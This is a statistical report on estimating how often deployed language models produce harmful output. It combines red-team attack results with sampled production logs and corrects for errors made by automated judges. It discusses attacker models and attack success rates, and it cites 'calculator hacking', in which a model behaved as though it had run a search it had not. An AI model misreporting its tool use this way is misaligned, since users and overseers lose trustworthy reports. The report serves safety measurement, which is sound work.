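# Combining red-team tests and production logs to estimate how often a deployed AI model produces harmful output

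## The harm rate and the two sources of evidence about it

The harm rate of a deployed AI model is the share of its responses, in a stated period and product, that a fixed policy counts as harmful. This report covers large language models, which write replies to users in chat products such as ChatGPT. Developers set policies on what a reply must not contain, such as help with a violent crime, and train the models to follow them, but the training sometimes fails. To estimate how often, a developer can use production logs, which record what real users asked and what the model answered, or red-team tests, in which people or programs try to make the model misbehave. The logs are representative of ordinary use but contain very few harmful responses, while the tests produce many, in proportions that have little to do with ordinary use.

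### The quantity to estimate

A language model writes by drawing one fragment of text after another from a probability distribution, so it can refuse a prompt once and answer the same prompt in full the next time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five openly available models repeatedly. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always took the most likely next fragment. When it drew fragments at random and had 10,000 tries at each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

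Each prompt x therefore has a probability q(x) that the response to it is harmful. ("Prompt" here covers everything the model has in front of it, including the earlier turns of the conversation.) Live traffic is the prompts and conversations that real users send, and p(x) is the share of live traffic that prompt x makes up. The harm rate is the average of the first over the second:

θ = Σ p(x) · q(x)

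A prompt that produces harmful output half the time adds almost nothing to this sum if one person sends it once a year, while very common prompts can add a lot even if each is very unlikely to produce harmful output. Angell and colleagues point out that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of harmful output per query, receiving a million queries a day, produces about one harmful output a day on average.

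Social media companies have used the same kind of average for years. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of a day's views that went to content violating that day's policy. Pinterest weights each item by its views, because a single post may get a great many views or none.

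The harm rate as defined here counts responses, and counting conversations or users instead would give a different figure. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. For possible signs of psychosis or mania, the figures were 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages. These figures measure distress among users, not how the model replied, but the rate of harmful responses also depends on the unit. Suppose 7 responses in 100,000 are harmful and each user receives 50 responses a week, spread over five conversations of ten responses each. If each response is equally likely to be harmful, independently of the others, about 0.07% of conversations contain a harmful response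 and about 0.35% of users receive one in a week. If a few users receive most of the harmful responses, the share of users affected is far smaller, while the rate per response is still 7 in 100,000.

The harm rate depends on the period in which it is measured. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour in ChatGPT logs across several models. In the median category, the rate varied more while one model was deployed than between that model and the next. Users may not account for all of this variation, because OpenAI also updated the model's standing instructions during that time.

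A harm rate for chat does not carry over to a coding agent built on the same model, because people ask the two for different things and the agent can also edit files and send network requests. Many products also have filters that stop a harmful response before the user sees it, so one has to choose whether to estimate how often the model writes harmful text or how often that text reaches anyone. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety document published with the model, gives a forecast for the model's own output of about 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 conversation turns.

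The policy has to stay fixed too, because a change in its definitions can by itself lower the harm rate. For the same card, OpenAI merged its "hate" and "harassment" tests into one, and it cautioned against comparing the new scores with those in older cards, since policies, graders and datasets change over time.

### What each source contains

To get a harm rate from production logs, the record of live traffic, a developer draws a random sample and has a judge, either a person or another model, label each response as harmful or not. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026, and a GPT-5 model labelled the last response in each. The sample excludes users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It also excludes Temporary Chats, business accounts on ChatGPT Enterprise, traffic from outside software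 that calls the model directly, the coding product Codex, and any conversation with a file attached. Users with something to hide may well prefer Temporary Chats. The resulting rate describes only the included traffic, and we can only guess whether the excluded traffic has a higher or lower harm rate.

A red-team set is a collection of prompts that people or programs wrote or selected because they are likely to provoke harmful output. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers several types. OpenAI drew the "challenging prompts" from production data, focusing on cases that its existing models handled badly. Other prompts come from attacker models, which OpenAI instructed to get past the defences of earlier GPT models. A further test uses attackers that adapt to the model's answers over several turns. OpenAI runs the first two tests without the safeguards that surround the model in the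 live product, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average production traffic.

The usual summary of such a test is the attack success rate, the fraction of attacks that a judge counts as producing the unwanted behaviour. This rate is not always measured in the same way. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a published comparison in which one attack method scored 0.89 and another scored 0.31. The higher-scoring method had 392 tries at each prompt, while the other had one. A prompt that works only 1% of the time will work at least once in 392 tries with probability 0.98, so the comparison could not show which method was better. The paper also reports that some supposedly harmful prompts in another published set were harmless, including a request for tips on using adult dating apps.

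In live traffic, the model responds to each prompt once. Red-team results are therefore relevant to the harm rate only if they come from single tries and use the same policy and a judge of the same quality. A "best of 392" score instead estimates the chance that at least one of 392 tries produces harmful output.

Even when all of that is in order, the two sources can give very different figures for the same model. Williams and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 broke the policy on depictions of violence on 9.1% of challenging prompts and in 11.4 of every 100,000 live responses, a gap of about 800-fold. Both figures can be right, because they average q(x) over different prompts. For example, if 0.05% of live traffic resembles the red-team set and fails 10% of the time, it contributes 5 harmful responses per 100,000 live responses. If the remaining 99.95% fails at a rate of 5 per 100,000, the total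 is about 10 per 100,000, while a red-team test of the same model would give 10%.

The imaginary model shows why neither source is enough by itself. The red-team result covers only half of the harm, and converting it into a contribution to θ requires the 0.05% share, which only the logs can supply. The conversion also assumes that the model fails equally often on red-team prompts and their live counterparts, which may not hold. The red-team figure is not a safe upper limit either. GPT-5.4 failed none of its challenging prompts on extremism, but the judge still flagged 4.6 live responses per 100,000 in that category.

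Judges make mistakes, and the mistakes do far more damage in the logs. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as

measured rate = (true positive rate) · θ + (false positive rate) · (1 − θ)

where the true positive rate is the share of harmful responses that the judge catches and the false positive rate is the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. Take a judge that catches 90% and wrongly flags 0.1%. On a red-team set with a true failure rate of 10%, it reports 9.1%, which is close enough for most purposes. On live traffic with a true rate of 7 per 100,000, it reports about 106 per 100,000, and 94% of what it flags is harmless. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A low measured rate gives some reassurance, since a judge that flags 11 responses in 100,000 cannot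 be raising false alarms much more often than that. Most of the 11 could still be false.

### Error in an estimate of a rare rate

If a developer repeated the whole exercise many times, drawing and labelling a new sample each time, the estimates would vary. Bias is the difference between their average and the true harm rate. Variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average, and the standard error is its square root, which gives a typical size for that distance. A larger sample reduces the variance but not the bias that comes from sampling the wrong users or prompts, or from using a poor judge.

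Mean squared error, which equals the variance plus the square of the bias, lets us compare a noisy estimate that is right on average with a steadier one that is slightly off. Suppose the true rate is 7 per 100,000 and the developer labels 200,000 randomly drawn live responses, about the number of conversations Williams and colleagues had for each of the three older models in their study. An estimate from these labels alone, a logs-only estimate, has no bias if the sample is random and the judge is perfect. Its standard error is about 1.9 per 100,000, so its mean squared error is 3.5 in squared units. Now suppose that a combined estimate, which also uses red-team results, has a standard error of only 0.9 but a bias of 1.5. Its mean squared error is 0.81 + 2.25, or about 3.1, slightly lower than that of the logs-only estimate. With a bias of 2, its mean squared error would be higher, at 4.8.

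Red-team data become less useful as more live responses are labelled. With 1.4 million labelled live responses, the logs-only estimate has a mean squared error of 0.5, while a combined estimate with a bias of 1.5 has one of at least 2.25, however small its variance. Red-team data therefore help most when there are few labelled live responses relative to how rare the harm is.

How scarce is scarce? For a simple random sample of n responses, the standard error of the estimated rate is √(θ(1 − θ)/n). Dividing by θ gives the relative standard error, and when θ is tiny the factor (1 − θ) is practically 1, which leaves

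relative standard error ≈ 1 / √(nθ)

The quantity nθ is the expected number of harmful cases in the sample. The precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on the number of harmful cases. A relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 of them, which means labelling roughly 1.4 million responses at a harm rate of 7 per 100,000.

| Relative standard error | Harmful cases needed | Responses to label at 7 per 100,000 | Responses to label at 1 per 100,000 |
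|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 57,000 | 400,000 |
| 20% | 25 | 360,000 | 2.5 million |
| 10% | 100 | 1.4 million | 10 million |
| 5% | 400 | 5.7 million | 40 million |

Ten per cent is a modest standard of precision. A 95% interval around an estimate of 7 would run from about 5.6 to 8.4. If a new model is truly 20% safer than the old one and the developer measures both on samples of this size, the difference is about one and a half standard errors, which chance alone could easily produce. The table's figures also somewhat overstate precision, because they are calculated as if responses were independent. Responses from the same conversation tend to be harmful or harmless together, so they carry less information than the same number from separate conversations.

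At still lower rates, the sample may contain no harmful cases. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) worked with 100,000 conversations in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* and note that a true rate of about 3 per 100,000 gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one event. Finding no harmful cases in a sample of that size therefore does little to rule out lower rates. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A sample of one million would have about a 10% chance of containing one.

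Machine labelling has made it more practical to label the large numbers of responses in the table. Dobi and colleagues report that Pinterest's system processes more than a million items a day, at about a twentieth of the cost of human review. A developer with a similar system could label 1.4 million responses in a day or two and get one reasonably good estimate for one category of harm. Labelling becomes difficult again when the developer wants a separate estimate for each week, language and product, or wants human experts to check the labels because the model judge raises too many false alarms.

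Combining the two sources is attractive because red-team tests find harmful cases in far fewer responses. A thousand red-team responses with a failure rate of 10% contain about 100 harmful cases, as many as would be expected in 1.4 million live responses at a rate of 7 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues suggest that future work could skew the sample towards likely failures and then correct for the skew. No developer appears to have published an estimate for a language model that formally combines red-team results with production logs, so the case for doing so rests largely on theory from survey sampling and related fields. One question is how much of the variance red-team data can remove, since the 100 cases help estimate the failure rate for only some kinds of prompt and the logs must still supply the rest. Another is whether this reduction holds when neither source is a random sample,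 because red-team prompts are picked for having made earlier models fail and logs are filtered by privacy settings and product.

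## Estimating the rate from live traffic alone

Nearly every response labeled in a uniform random sample of live traffic is harmless. Methods that survey statisticians have known for decades can give a much more precise estimate from the same number of labels, without any outside data. A combined estimate therefore has to improve on the best logs-only estimate.

### Weighting each label by its chance of selection

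The usual remedy is to label suspicious responses more often than others and then correct the imbalance with weights. Suppose a classifier that takes little compute gives every response in the log a risk score, and responses with higher scores are more likely to be sampled for labeling. Harmful responses are then overrepresented in the sample, so the developer weights each label by the inverse of its selection probability. A response with a 1 in 50 chance of selection counts as 50 responses, and one with a 1 in 5,000 chance counts as 5,000.

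Let the log hold N responses, let y_i be 1 if response i is harmful and 0 if it is not, and let π_i be the probability that response i enters the sample. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which dates from 1952, is

θ̂ = (1/N) · Σ y_i / π_i

where the sum runs over the sampled responses. A harmful response adds 1/π_i to the sum with probability π_i and otherwise adds nothing, so on average it adds exactly 1. The estimate is therefore right on average, however good or bad the risk scores are.

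Weighting works only if every response has some chance of being selected. A developer who labels only the responses that the classifier flags will miss all the harm it does not flag, and weighting cannot correct for this. It also cannot correct for harm in traffic that never reaches the sample, such as the Temporary Chats missing from OpenAI's data.

The Hansen-Hurwitz estimator, from 1943, does the same job when the developer makes m separate draws and the same response can come up more than once. If each draw picks response i with probability p_i, the estimate is

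θ̂ = (1/m) · Σ y_i / (N · p_i)

with the sum running over the draws. Its variance shows what a good or bad risk score does. Write g_i for N · p_i, which is 1 for every response in a uniform sample and 10 for a response with ten times the usual chance of selection. Then

variance = (θ · A − θ²) / m

where A is the average of 1/g_i over the harmful responses in the log. In a uniform sample A is 1. For rare harm θ² is negligible, so A is simply the factor by which the risk scores multiply the variance.

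Suppose 90% of harmful responses have 12 times the usual chance of selection, but the classifier misjudges the other 10% and gives them half the usual chance. The sample will contain almost 11 times as many harmful responses as a uniform one, but A is 0.9/12 + 0.1/0.5, or 0.275, so the variance falls by a factor of only 3.6. This is because the number of harmful responses in the sample depends on the average of g, while the variance depends on the average of 1/g, which a few badly misjudged responses can dominate. If just 1% of harmful responses have a hundredth of the usual chance and the rest have 12 times the usual chance, A is 1.08, and a uniform sample would have been better. Such an estimate will look steady most of the time but jump when the sample happens to include one of the misjudged responses, which has a weight of 100.

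Developers should therefore avoid relying too heavily on the scores. According to *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026), an item's ideal selection probability is proportional to the square root of its contribution to the variance. For rare harm, that contribution is roughly proportional to the chance that the response is harmful, so a response 100 times as likely to be harmful as another should be only about ten times as likely to be selected. A developer who has no good scores at the start can label responses in batches and revise the selection probabilities after each batch, as *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) does.

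Unequal weights have a cost, and a common way to express it is Kish's formula for the effective sample size, the size of a simple random sample that would give the same precision:

effective sample size = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

where w_i is the weight on label i. If 90 labels have weight 1 and ten have weight 20, the formula gives about 21 instead of 100. It takes no account of which labels turned out to be harmful, though, and for rare harm this can make it badly misleading.

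### Pinterest's daily measurements

Pinterest has run a system of this kind every day for over a year. The system that Dobi and colleagues describe gives each item a sampling weight of

w = C · (s + ε)

where C is the number of views the item received that day, s is a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models and ε is a small constant that keeps every item's chance of selection above zero. New items without a score get the day's median. The estimate is a ratio version of Hansen-Hurwitz, with the weighted views of violating items divided by the weighted views of all sampled items.

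Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day, depending on the policy. In three policy areas, sampling by risk score as well as views raised the share of violating items in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 over sampling by views alone. When comparing one week with another, Pinterest can usually detect a change of 5% to 6.5% of the average level (with 80% probability, at the 5% significance level).

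Variance does not fall by these same factors. Pinterest does not publish its absolute rates, but Dobi and colleagues ran a simulation with 300,000 items, of which 0.5% were violating, and 10,000 labels. Using the risk score raised the violating share of the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and made the confidence interval 46% narrower, so the variance fell by a factor of about 3.4. They then raised the score to the fourth power to favour risky items much more strongly. This increased the violating share of the sample to 20%, but a few items with very large weights dominated every estimate, so the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score and about 1.6 times as wide as with no score.

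The simulation also tested what happens when the risk score gets worse, as it might if users change their behaviour and nobody retrains the classifier. Moderate and severe deterioration widened the interval by 27% and 63%, while the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true rate.

Kish's formula was a poor guide to precision in these tests. With the plain score, it put the effective sample size at 43% of the number of labels, compared with 100% for a sample with equal weights, even though the interval was much narrower than with equal weights. The formula treats all variation in weights as a loss, but the method works because the small weights fall mostly on violating items. When the score deteriorated and the interval widened, the formula's result hardly changed. It did fall to 1% in the fourth-power test, so it is still useful for detecting extreme weights. Pinterest also monitors the number of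 violating items in the sample, which is the better guide when harm is rare.

Only part of this carries over to a language model, because Pinterest measures content shown to users, not the output of a model. One label on a popular post covers all its views, but a chat response usually has one reader, so only the risk score would help. Pinterest's violations are also probably far more common than harmful chat responses. In the paper's planning formula, the smallest detectable weekly change is about 0.76 times the half-width of a daily 95% interval. In the policy area with 10,000 labels a day, a detectable change of 5% then implies a daily standard error of about 3.4%, as precise as a simple random sample with nearly 900 violating cases. Given the 10.8-fold increase in violating items, those 10,000 labels are equivalent to at most 108,000 random ones. If the formula applies, at least 0.8% of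 views therefore went to violating content. With the same number of labels and the same increase, a developer whose chatbot produced 7 harmful responses per 100,000 would find about eight a day and could detect only weekly changes of more than 50%.

### Splitting a label budget over prompt groups

A simpler design needs no score for each response. The developer sorts live traffic into prompt groups, such as medical questions or requests about weapons, and decides how many labels to spend on each. If group g makes up a share W_g of live traffic, has harm rate r_g and receives n_g randomly chosen labels, then

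θ̂ = Σ W_g · r̂_g

variance = Σ W_g² · r_g(1 − r_g) / n_g

where r̂_g is the harm rate among the group's labelled responses.

One more label in group g lowers the variance by about W_g² · r_g(1 − r_g) / n_g². If this amount were larger in one group than in another, moving a label from the second to the first would reduce the total variance. At the best split it must be the same in every group, which gives

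n_g proportional to W_g · √(r_g(1 − r_g))

This rule is usually called Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman's 1934 paper, though *Optimality of the recursive Neyman allocation* (2021) also credits Tchuprov, who published it in 1923. Like the rule for single responses, it uses a square root, so if two groups have the same traffic share and one has 100 times the harm rate of the other, the group with the higher rate should get about ten times as many labels.

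In the imaginary model from earlier, 0.05% of live traffic fails 10% of the time and the rest fails at a rate of 5 per 100,000. If 200,000 labels are split in proportion to traffic, the risky group gets 100 and the standard error is 2.2 per 100,000, barely better than without groups. Neyman allocation gives the risky group about 4,200 labels, which cuts the variance by 45% and brings the standard error down to 1.6 per 100,000. About 98% of the remaining variance comes from ordinary traffic, which produces half of the harm at a very low rate, so adding more labels to the risky group would barely reduce the standard error further.

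Proportional allocation does so little here because harmful outputs are rare. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) recommend it as the starting point for evaluating language models in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*. They grouped responses by an automatic score and found that sampling each group in proportion to its size cut the mean squared error substantially in most cases. But they were measuring outcomes such as whether people prefer one response to another, where the rate can be near 10% in one group and 90% in another. When nearly every group has a rate close to zero, differences between groups account for little of the variance, so a large improvement requires oversampling the risky groups.

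Oversampling requires a guess at the harm rates, which are what the developer set out to measure. *TS-Neyman* (2026) treats this as a sequential problem, because the same labels must be used both to learn how variable each group is and to compute the final estimate. When harm is rare, labelling a small pilot sample first can fail. A pilot of 1,000 responses from the ordinary traffic above has a 95% chance of containing no harmful ones. The estimated r_g is then zero, and the rule assigns no further labels to ordinary traffic, which makes up 99.95% of live traffic.

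Taking the guesses from an automatic judge is also risky. Liu and colleagues tested this on 19 question-answering systems for which they had human labels on every answer, so they could calculate the exact error of any split. Compared with proportional allocation, the judge-based split lowered the mean squared error for 13 systems and raised it for six. The changes ranged from a 49.5% decrease to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the judge rated all the answers in the top-scoring group as almost certainly good, so that group got five labels instead of 25, but people rejected 23% of its answers. The corresponding mistake in harm measurement would be to give a large group too few labels because a classifier rates it as almost certainly safe. Making the judge's probabilities less extreme before calculating the split reduced the error in 20 of 27 configurations, and making them more extreme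 increased it in 26. A developer who has to guess should therefore stay closer to proportional allocation than the split calculated from the judge's scores, or at least set a generous minimum number of labels for every group.

The rule sometimes assigns a group more labels than it has conversations. In the example, a log of 1.3 million conversations, about the size of the one Williams and colleagues used, would contain only 650 from the risky group, but the rule assigns that group 4,200 labels. The developer can then label all 650, apply the rule again to the remaining groups and labels, and repeat if another group is too small. *Optimality of the recursive Neyman allocation* proves that this procedure gives the best possible split of the labels.

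### Correcting for the judge's errors

All the formulas so far take the labels as correct. If the judge catches a share t of harmful responses and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, the measured rate is t · θ + f · (1 − θ), as before. Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

θ̂ = (measured rate − f) / (t − f)

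Suppose the true rate is 7 per 100,000 and the judge catches every harmful response but wrongly flags a fraction f of harmless ones, where f is 1 in 10,000. The measured rate is then about 17 per 100,000, and 10 of every 17 flagged responses are harmless. Subtracting the 10 gives the true rate, but the developer must know f very accurately to do this. If the developer thinks f is 1.3 in 10,000, the corrected estimate is 4 per 100,000 instead of 7.

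Estimating f that accurately, with a standard error of 1 per 100,000, would require people to check about a million harmless responses. If they instead checked a million random live responses and counted the harmful ones, they could estimate the harm rate with a standard error of only 0.8 per 100,000, without using a judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) find more generally, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, that corrected judge labels have the greatest advantage over human labels alone when the true rate is near one half, whereas the rate of rare harm is close to zero.

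A small validation set can hide the problem. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of review comments made similar points, and tested it on 94 pairs that did not make similar points. It got 91 right, so the estimate of f is 3.2%. The correction would turn any measured rate below 3.2% into a negative number, so the paper set those estimates to zero. That may be tolerable when similar pairs are fairly common, but for harm at a few cases per 100,000, even 94 correct answers out of 94 would not show whether the judge was usable.

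Missed harm is a separate problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a judge monitoring AI agents that handle customer transactions caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. It flagged nothing in the main batch, and the correction cannot recover the true rate from a measured rate of zero. Even when the judge flags something, dividing by t − f magnifies any error in the numerator. The variance grows with 1/(t − f)², so a judge that catches 20% of harmful responses gives about 20 times the variance of one that catches 90%, if the other errors stay the same.

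Red-team sets contain plenty of harmful responses for measuring t and f, but both rates may differ on live traffic. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid even if the share of harmful responses in the validation set is very different from that in live traffic. Their proof assumes that the judge flags harmful responses at the same rate in both places, and that its rate of flagging harmless responses is also the same in both. Experience in medicine gives reason to doubt this assumption. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that tests err mostly on people close to the line between healthy and ill, and that the number of such people differs between populations. A pregnancy test would seem more accurate among women at an antenatal clinic than in the wider community, where some women are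 in the first days of pregnancy. A test developed in a high-risk group tends to have lower sensitivity (t) and higher specificity (1 − f) in a low-risk group.

The harmless responses in a red-team set are mostly refusals and partial answers to dangerous requests, and these are easy to mistake for harm. Most live traffic is clearly harmless. A judge could well flag 2% of harmless red-team responses but only 0.01% of harmless live ones, and a developer who used 2% in the correction would get a negative harm rate. The value of t can also be wrong if harmful live responses are subtler than those that attacks produce. A judge's error rates vary even within red-team data. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared several safety judges with more than 6,000 human labels on responses to attacks and found that the judges' accuracy varied by attack, model and topic, and was often close to chance.

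A judge's error rates can also change from one model to the next. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used the same judges to grade two models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, t − f was 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's answers and 0.09 on Gemma 3's. When the study used shared error rates for both models, a corrected comparison gave a confident result in the wrong direction. A developer who measures a judge's errors on one model and applies them to its successor runs the same risk.

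### Checking a random fraction of the judge's decisions

It is safer to measure the judge's errors on the very traffic in question. People check a known random fraction of the responses that the judge flagged and a known random fraction of those it did not. The estimate is then

θ̂ = F · c₁ + (1 − F) · c₀

where F is the share of responses that the judge flagged, c₁ is the share of checked flagged responses that people find harmful, and c₀ is the same share for checked unflagged responses. This is the prompt-group estimator again, with the judge's decision defining the groups. It needs no assumption about t or f, and a bad judge costs precision but causes no bias. The two fractions can be very different, and Neyman allocation suggests that they should be.

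Pinterest does something similar by sending human reviewers a random subsample of each day's items. Dobi and colleagues recommend applying the Rogan-Gladen correction, with error rates estimated from that subsample, once f reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the example above, f is more than half the measured rate.

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, is a newer method for the same task. The judge labels a large sample, people label a small random part of it, and the estimate is

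θ̂ = (judge's rate on the large sample) − (average of judge's label minus human label on the small one)

The second term removes the judge's bias without separate estimates of t and f. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the judge's labels by a factor λ, so that a poor judge has less influence. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that PPI has smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples. They also show that for yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best λ reaches the efficiency bound, the smallest large-sample variance any well-behaved estimator can have when the human-labelled part is a simple random subset.

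The methods differ a great deal when harm is rare. Suppose the true rate is 7 per 100,000, and the judge catches 90% of harmful responses, wrongly flags 1 harmless response in 10,000 and labels a million random live responses. It will flag about 163, of which 63 are harmful, and miss seven. The developer can afford about 10,000 human labels. The variance formulas give these standard errors:

| Use of about 10,000 human labels | Standard error per 100,000 |
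|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen, with t known exactly | 11.1 |
| PPI | 10.3 |
| Human labels on a random sample, no judge | 8.3 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 6.7 |
| Check every flagged response and 10,000 random unflagged ones | 2.8 |

PPI does worse than using no judge, because false alarms outnumber harmful responses and each one adds noise to the correction. PPI++ avoids this by multiplying the judge's labels by about 0.38. The developer could not find that figure from the data, since 10,000 random live responses contain on average less than one harmful case. The last method does much better because people check all 163 flagged responses, whereas a random sample of 10,000 would include only one or two of them.

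Other work also suggests that choosing a good sample should come before refining the formula. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) applies PPI++ separately within groups, with a different λ for each, and shows that in large samples this is at least as precise as using one λ for all groups. But after Liu and colleagues had sorted responses into ten groups by score, even the best possible linear correction of this type reduced the mean squared error by only a further 1% to 5%.

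The method in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) reduces variance by allowing a little bias. It estimates the failure rate, t and f together, but restricts t and f to ranges that are plausible given the human labels. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that did not use groups, and by up to about 30% when responses were also grouped by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce. However, if the human labels include almost no harmful cases, the plausible range for t is very wide and the restriction helps little.

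All these methods assume the human labels are correct. But people disagree about borderline responses, and *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) shows that the usual ways of collecting and combining their ratings can give misleading results. The written policy and the procedure for settling disagreements are part of the definition of the harm rate.

The standard error of 2.8 in the table also makes the last method look more reliable than it is. The judge missed seven harmful responses in the million, and there is a 93% chance that none of them is among the 10,000 unflagged responses that people check. In that case, the estimate is about 6.3 per 100,000. If one of them is in the sample, it counts as about 100 responses and the estimate rises to about 16 per 100,000. A developer who finds no harm in 10,000 unflagged responses can say with 95% confidence only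 that the judge misses fewer than about 30 harmful responses per 100,000, which is several times the rate it caught. Checking a larger share of the unflagged responses with high risk scores, and weighting the results to correct for this, helps if the scores still separate harmful from harmless responses below the judge's threshold. Harmful responses that get ordinary scores from both the classifier and the judge take about as many human checks to measure as they would with a uniform sample.

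## When red-team results carry over to live traffic

Red-team results can improve a harm-rate estimate only under certain conditions. Splitting the harm rate by prompt group is the easiest way to state them.

### The harm rate as a sum over prompt groups

Let W_g again be the share of live traffic in group g, and r_g the harm rate of that group in live traffic. Then

θ = Σ W_g · r_g

This holds for any grouping that puts every prompt in exactly one group. Only the logs can supply the shares W_g, so red-team results can help estimate only the group rates r_g.

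Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, propose a simple calculation of this kind. For each category of harm, they multiply the share of test prompts that the model does not refuse by the category's share of real conversations. In their example, they use Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rates on a public test set and traffic shares from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024.

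| Category | Test prompts not refused | Share of WildChat | Product, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 1.1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 6.9 |
| Violence and extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% | 901 |

The last column is calculated from the formula. The paper gives about 1,150 for violence and 120 for sexual content, which don't match the formula. The shares of prompts not refused differ by at most a factor of nine, while the products differ by a factor of about 800.

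Even so, these products are not yet harm rates, because a response can be harmless without being a refusal. The calculation also assumes that users who raise a topic get harmful answers as often as testers do. That is doubtful for sexual content, where a tester may ask for something prohibited while a user may just want help with a love scene.

Red-team results carry over to live traffic under two conditions. The first is the transfer assumption, that prompts in the same group have the same harm rate in the red-team set as in live traffic. The second is overlap, that every kind of prompt that matters in live traffic also appears in the data used to estimate its harm rate.

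Statisticians have studied both conditions in other fields. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) consider how to predict a model's performance in a new setting, such as another hospital, from data collected elsewhere. Their transfer assumption is that cases with the same recorded features have the same distribution of outcomes in both places. For overlap, they require a limit on the density ratio, which is how much more common a case is in the new setting than in the old data. If a kind of prompt makes up 1% of live traffic and 0.01% of the test set, its density ratio is 100, so each test response of that kind is weighted by 100. Weighting cannot correct for a kind of prompt that is missing from the test set.

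Red-team data can help estimate how often a model produces harmful output in live traffic only if some assumption links the two sources. Qiu, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Dobriban (2023) point out in *Efficient and Multiply Robust Risk Estimation under General Forms of Dataset Shift* that without such an assumption, other populations may differ from the target population in any way, so the only estimate left is the average over the target's own data. Here the target is live traffic, and that average is the logs-only estimate.

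A developer does not need red-team data for every group, though. In the imaginary model from earlier, the developer can estimate the harm rate of the ordinary 99.95% of traffic from the logs, so the two conditions have to hold only for the risky 0.05%.

### Same input, same harm probability

The complete input to a language model fixes the probability of every possible response, so if a tester and a user send exactly the same input x to the same model, the harm probability q(x) is the same for both. In medicine, by contrast, the transfer assumption is always partly a guess, because two patients with the same age and symptoms may differ in ways that nobody recorded.

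The complete input includes the conversation so far, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the tools available and anything they have returned. The sampling settings, which control how random the responses are, and any safeguards that block or replace a response must also match. Kaur (2026) similarly argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a measured harm rate applies to a particular combination of model, testing procedure, scoring rule, threat model and sampling method, and that changing any of these can change the rate.

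Grouping is where the trouble starts. A group's harm rate is an average of q(x) over the prompts in it, so it depends on how common each prompt is. Write s_g for the group's harm rate in the red-team set, and let t(x|g) and p(x|g) be the shares of the group that prompt x makes up in the red-team set and in live traffic. Then

s_g − r_g = Σ q(x) · [t(x|g) − p(x|g)]

The difference is zero if all prompts in the group have the same harm probability or if both sources contain the same mix of prompts. Neither is likely for a group as broad as "weapons", where testers look for the hardest cases and many users ask about hunting or films.

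Narrower groups make the transfer assumption more plausible, but they also make overlap harder to achieve. At the extreme, each complete input is its own group, and the transfer assumption is exactly true. But very few live conversations exactly match one in the red-team set, including all earlier turns, so the red-team results would apply to almost no live traffic. Developers therefore have to accept groups that mix somewhat different prompts.

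The transfer assumption can also fail because the test leaves out part of the deployed system. A test without the product's filters will overstate how much harm reaches users, and a test with unrealistic tools can understate it. Williams and colleagues tracked "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Before looking at the live results for GPT-5.4, they forecast a rate of 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses by having the model answer real logged conversations in a test environment. The live rate was 35.2. The prompts came from real users, so the error seems to have come mainly from differences between the test environment and the live product.

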